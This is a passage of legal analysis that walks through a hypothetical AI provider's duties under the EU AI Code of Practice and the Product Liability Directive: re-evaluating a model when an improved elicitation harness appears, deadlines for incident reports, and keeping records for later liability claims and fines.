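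It is harder to decide whether the provider should have released the model on 15 February without further precautions. If harness C raised this model's score by the 60 per cent the paper reported, the model would solve 32 tasks, two more than the provider accepts. A critic could say this was enough to reopen the list under the provider's own cut-off rule. The provider could correctly reply that a rise from 5 to 8 tasks on an older model is weak evidence. But the safety margin has to allow for under-elicitation, and the provider could have limited access to the model for a few weeks without losing much. The critic's argument relies only on facts the provider had on 27 January, so the provider can't dismiss it as hindsight.

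The provider also chose the release date, so if its log contained an estimate that one more week would fix the crashes, the AI Office could reasonably ask why it didn't wait.

### The tools and the reproduction

The provider's decision in May is more open to challenge than its decision in February. Suppose the log entry for 15 March shows that the developers of harness C fixed the crashes on 2 March, and that the provider still left the harness out because nobody else had reproduced the results. By 5 April, when testing for the new tools has to begin, harness C has been public for almost 11 weeks. The provider has a working copy and 20 business days to test. It tests the model with the new tools and harness A, again gets 20 out of 100, and ships the tools on 10 May.

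Lack of time no longer excuses the omission. The provider's remaining argument is that harness C had not yet passed the verification test that Eder and colleagues propose. The Code's definition contains no such test, so harness C probably counts as state of the art on 10 May, although the AI Office has not ruled on the point.

A provider might also argue that the tools weren't a material change, since the score stayed at 20. It could know this only after testing, and nothing suggests that it had tested these particular tools before release.

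On 1 June the provider's own condition is met, because independent researchers have confirmed a method that more than doubles success on these tasks. Harness C solves 36 of the 60 tasks that had crashed in January, where harness A solved 12, and it still solves 9 of the other 40. The total of 45 is above the provider's level of concern, so the provider can't argue that the change is immaterial.

On the seven-week schedule from the section on improved methods, the provider tries the harness by 8 June, finishes testing by 6 July, decides by 13 July and sends the report by 20 July. If its own check confirms a score near 45, it should disable the new tools or restrict the model in the week of 8 June, before the report is ready. The text requires the provider to keep risks acceptable, but the timing of that step is an inference.

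The clock could have started earlier if the university group was one of the provider's independent evaluators, because the provider can normally hold back their findings for up to 30 business days. Thirty business days before 1 June is 20 April, so the provider might have known since then, in the middle of its tests for the new tools. The log should therefore record the day each finding reached the company as well as the day it was published.

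### The incident

The provider learns on Monday 6 September that criminals used its model. Its deadline for the first report depends on the kind of harm:

- 8 September if the attack caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- 11 September for a serious cybersecurity breach.
- 21 September for serious harm to a person's health.

The Code sets these deadlines in days but its Model Report deadlines in business days, so a provider shouldn't assume that weekends are excluded. The provider can argue that the disruption was reversible if the dispatch system was working again the next morning. Since it may not know this by 8 September, reporting by then is safest.

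The first report must cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the model's role, as far as the provider knows them. The provider can send the root cause analysis later. It must send further reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final one within 60 days after that. The provider must keep the incident documentation for at least five years after the incident or the date of the document, whichever is later. Under the Code's recitals, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

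The incident doesn't change the standard for the January and April evaluations. It is a new ground for updating the Model Report, and the provider's position depends on what it did in the summer. If the provider restricted the model in June and finished its report in July, the AI Office would mainly ask why the new safeguards failed. If it was still studying harness C on 3 September, it had left the model available for 94 days after the reproduction with a score above its own limit, which is unlikely to count as "a reasonable amount of time" on any reading.

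### The claim in 2030

The model reached the market after 8 December 2026, so the European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies if the country concerned has implemented it. The patient has three years to start proceedings from the date she knew, or should reasonably have known, of the injury, the defect and the company responsible. Even if she knew all three on the day of the attack, she has until September 2030. If she learned much later that an AI model was involved, the date on which she should have known is open to dispute.

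Once she presents facts that make her claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be proportionate and take trade secrets into account. If she asks, the court can also require the provider to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. A log with plainly written reasons meets that requirement better than thousands of raw outputs. If the provider withholds relevant evidence, it faces a presumption of a defect.

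The development risk defence will probably fail. The paper and code for harness C were public 26 days before release, so knowledge that could reveal the defect probably existed by then. It therefore matters little whether a court looks at the day of release or the whole period of control. The provider's best argument is that an unreproduced paper with crashing code wasn't yet part of the state of scientific knowledge. That argument is strongest for February and no longer holds by 1 June.

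In a negligence claim, the log helps the provider defend its release evaluation, since it shows a dated search and a real attempt to use the harness. The 15 March entry hurts the provider, because it shows that the team knew the harness worked and still left it out.

If the provider wrote less down, as a cautious lawyer might advise, it would lose its evidence for January, when it had a good explanation, and the patient's account of March would go largely unanswered. The paper and the date of the fix would still be public. A signatory would also breach Measure 10.1 if the choice it left unrecorded was a key decision. It is better to act on an embarrassing entry than to leave it out. If the provider had run the working harness in April, it would have learned about the danger before it added the tools.

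The provider also has to keep the record long enough to cover later claims and fines. The Code's ten-year period ends on 15 February 2037. If the new tools amounted to a substantial modification, a claim over the modified version could start as late as 10 May 2037, or later if an injury is slow to appear. Under its procedural rules, the European Commission's power to fine normally lapses after five years. For continuing conduct, the five years begin only when the conduct ends. A request for information restarts the period, but the total can't normally exceed ten years. If the provider failed to react to harness C until September 2027, the Commission could in principle fine it until September 2037. A provider that counts ten years from the day it withdraws the model, and keeps the file while any proceedings are open, avoids discarding its evidence a few months too early.
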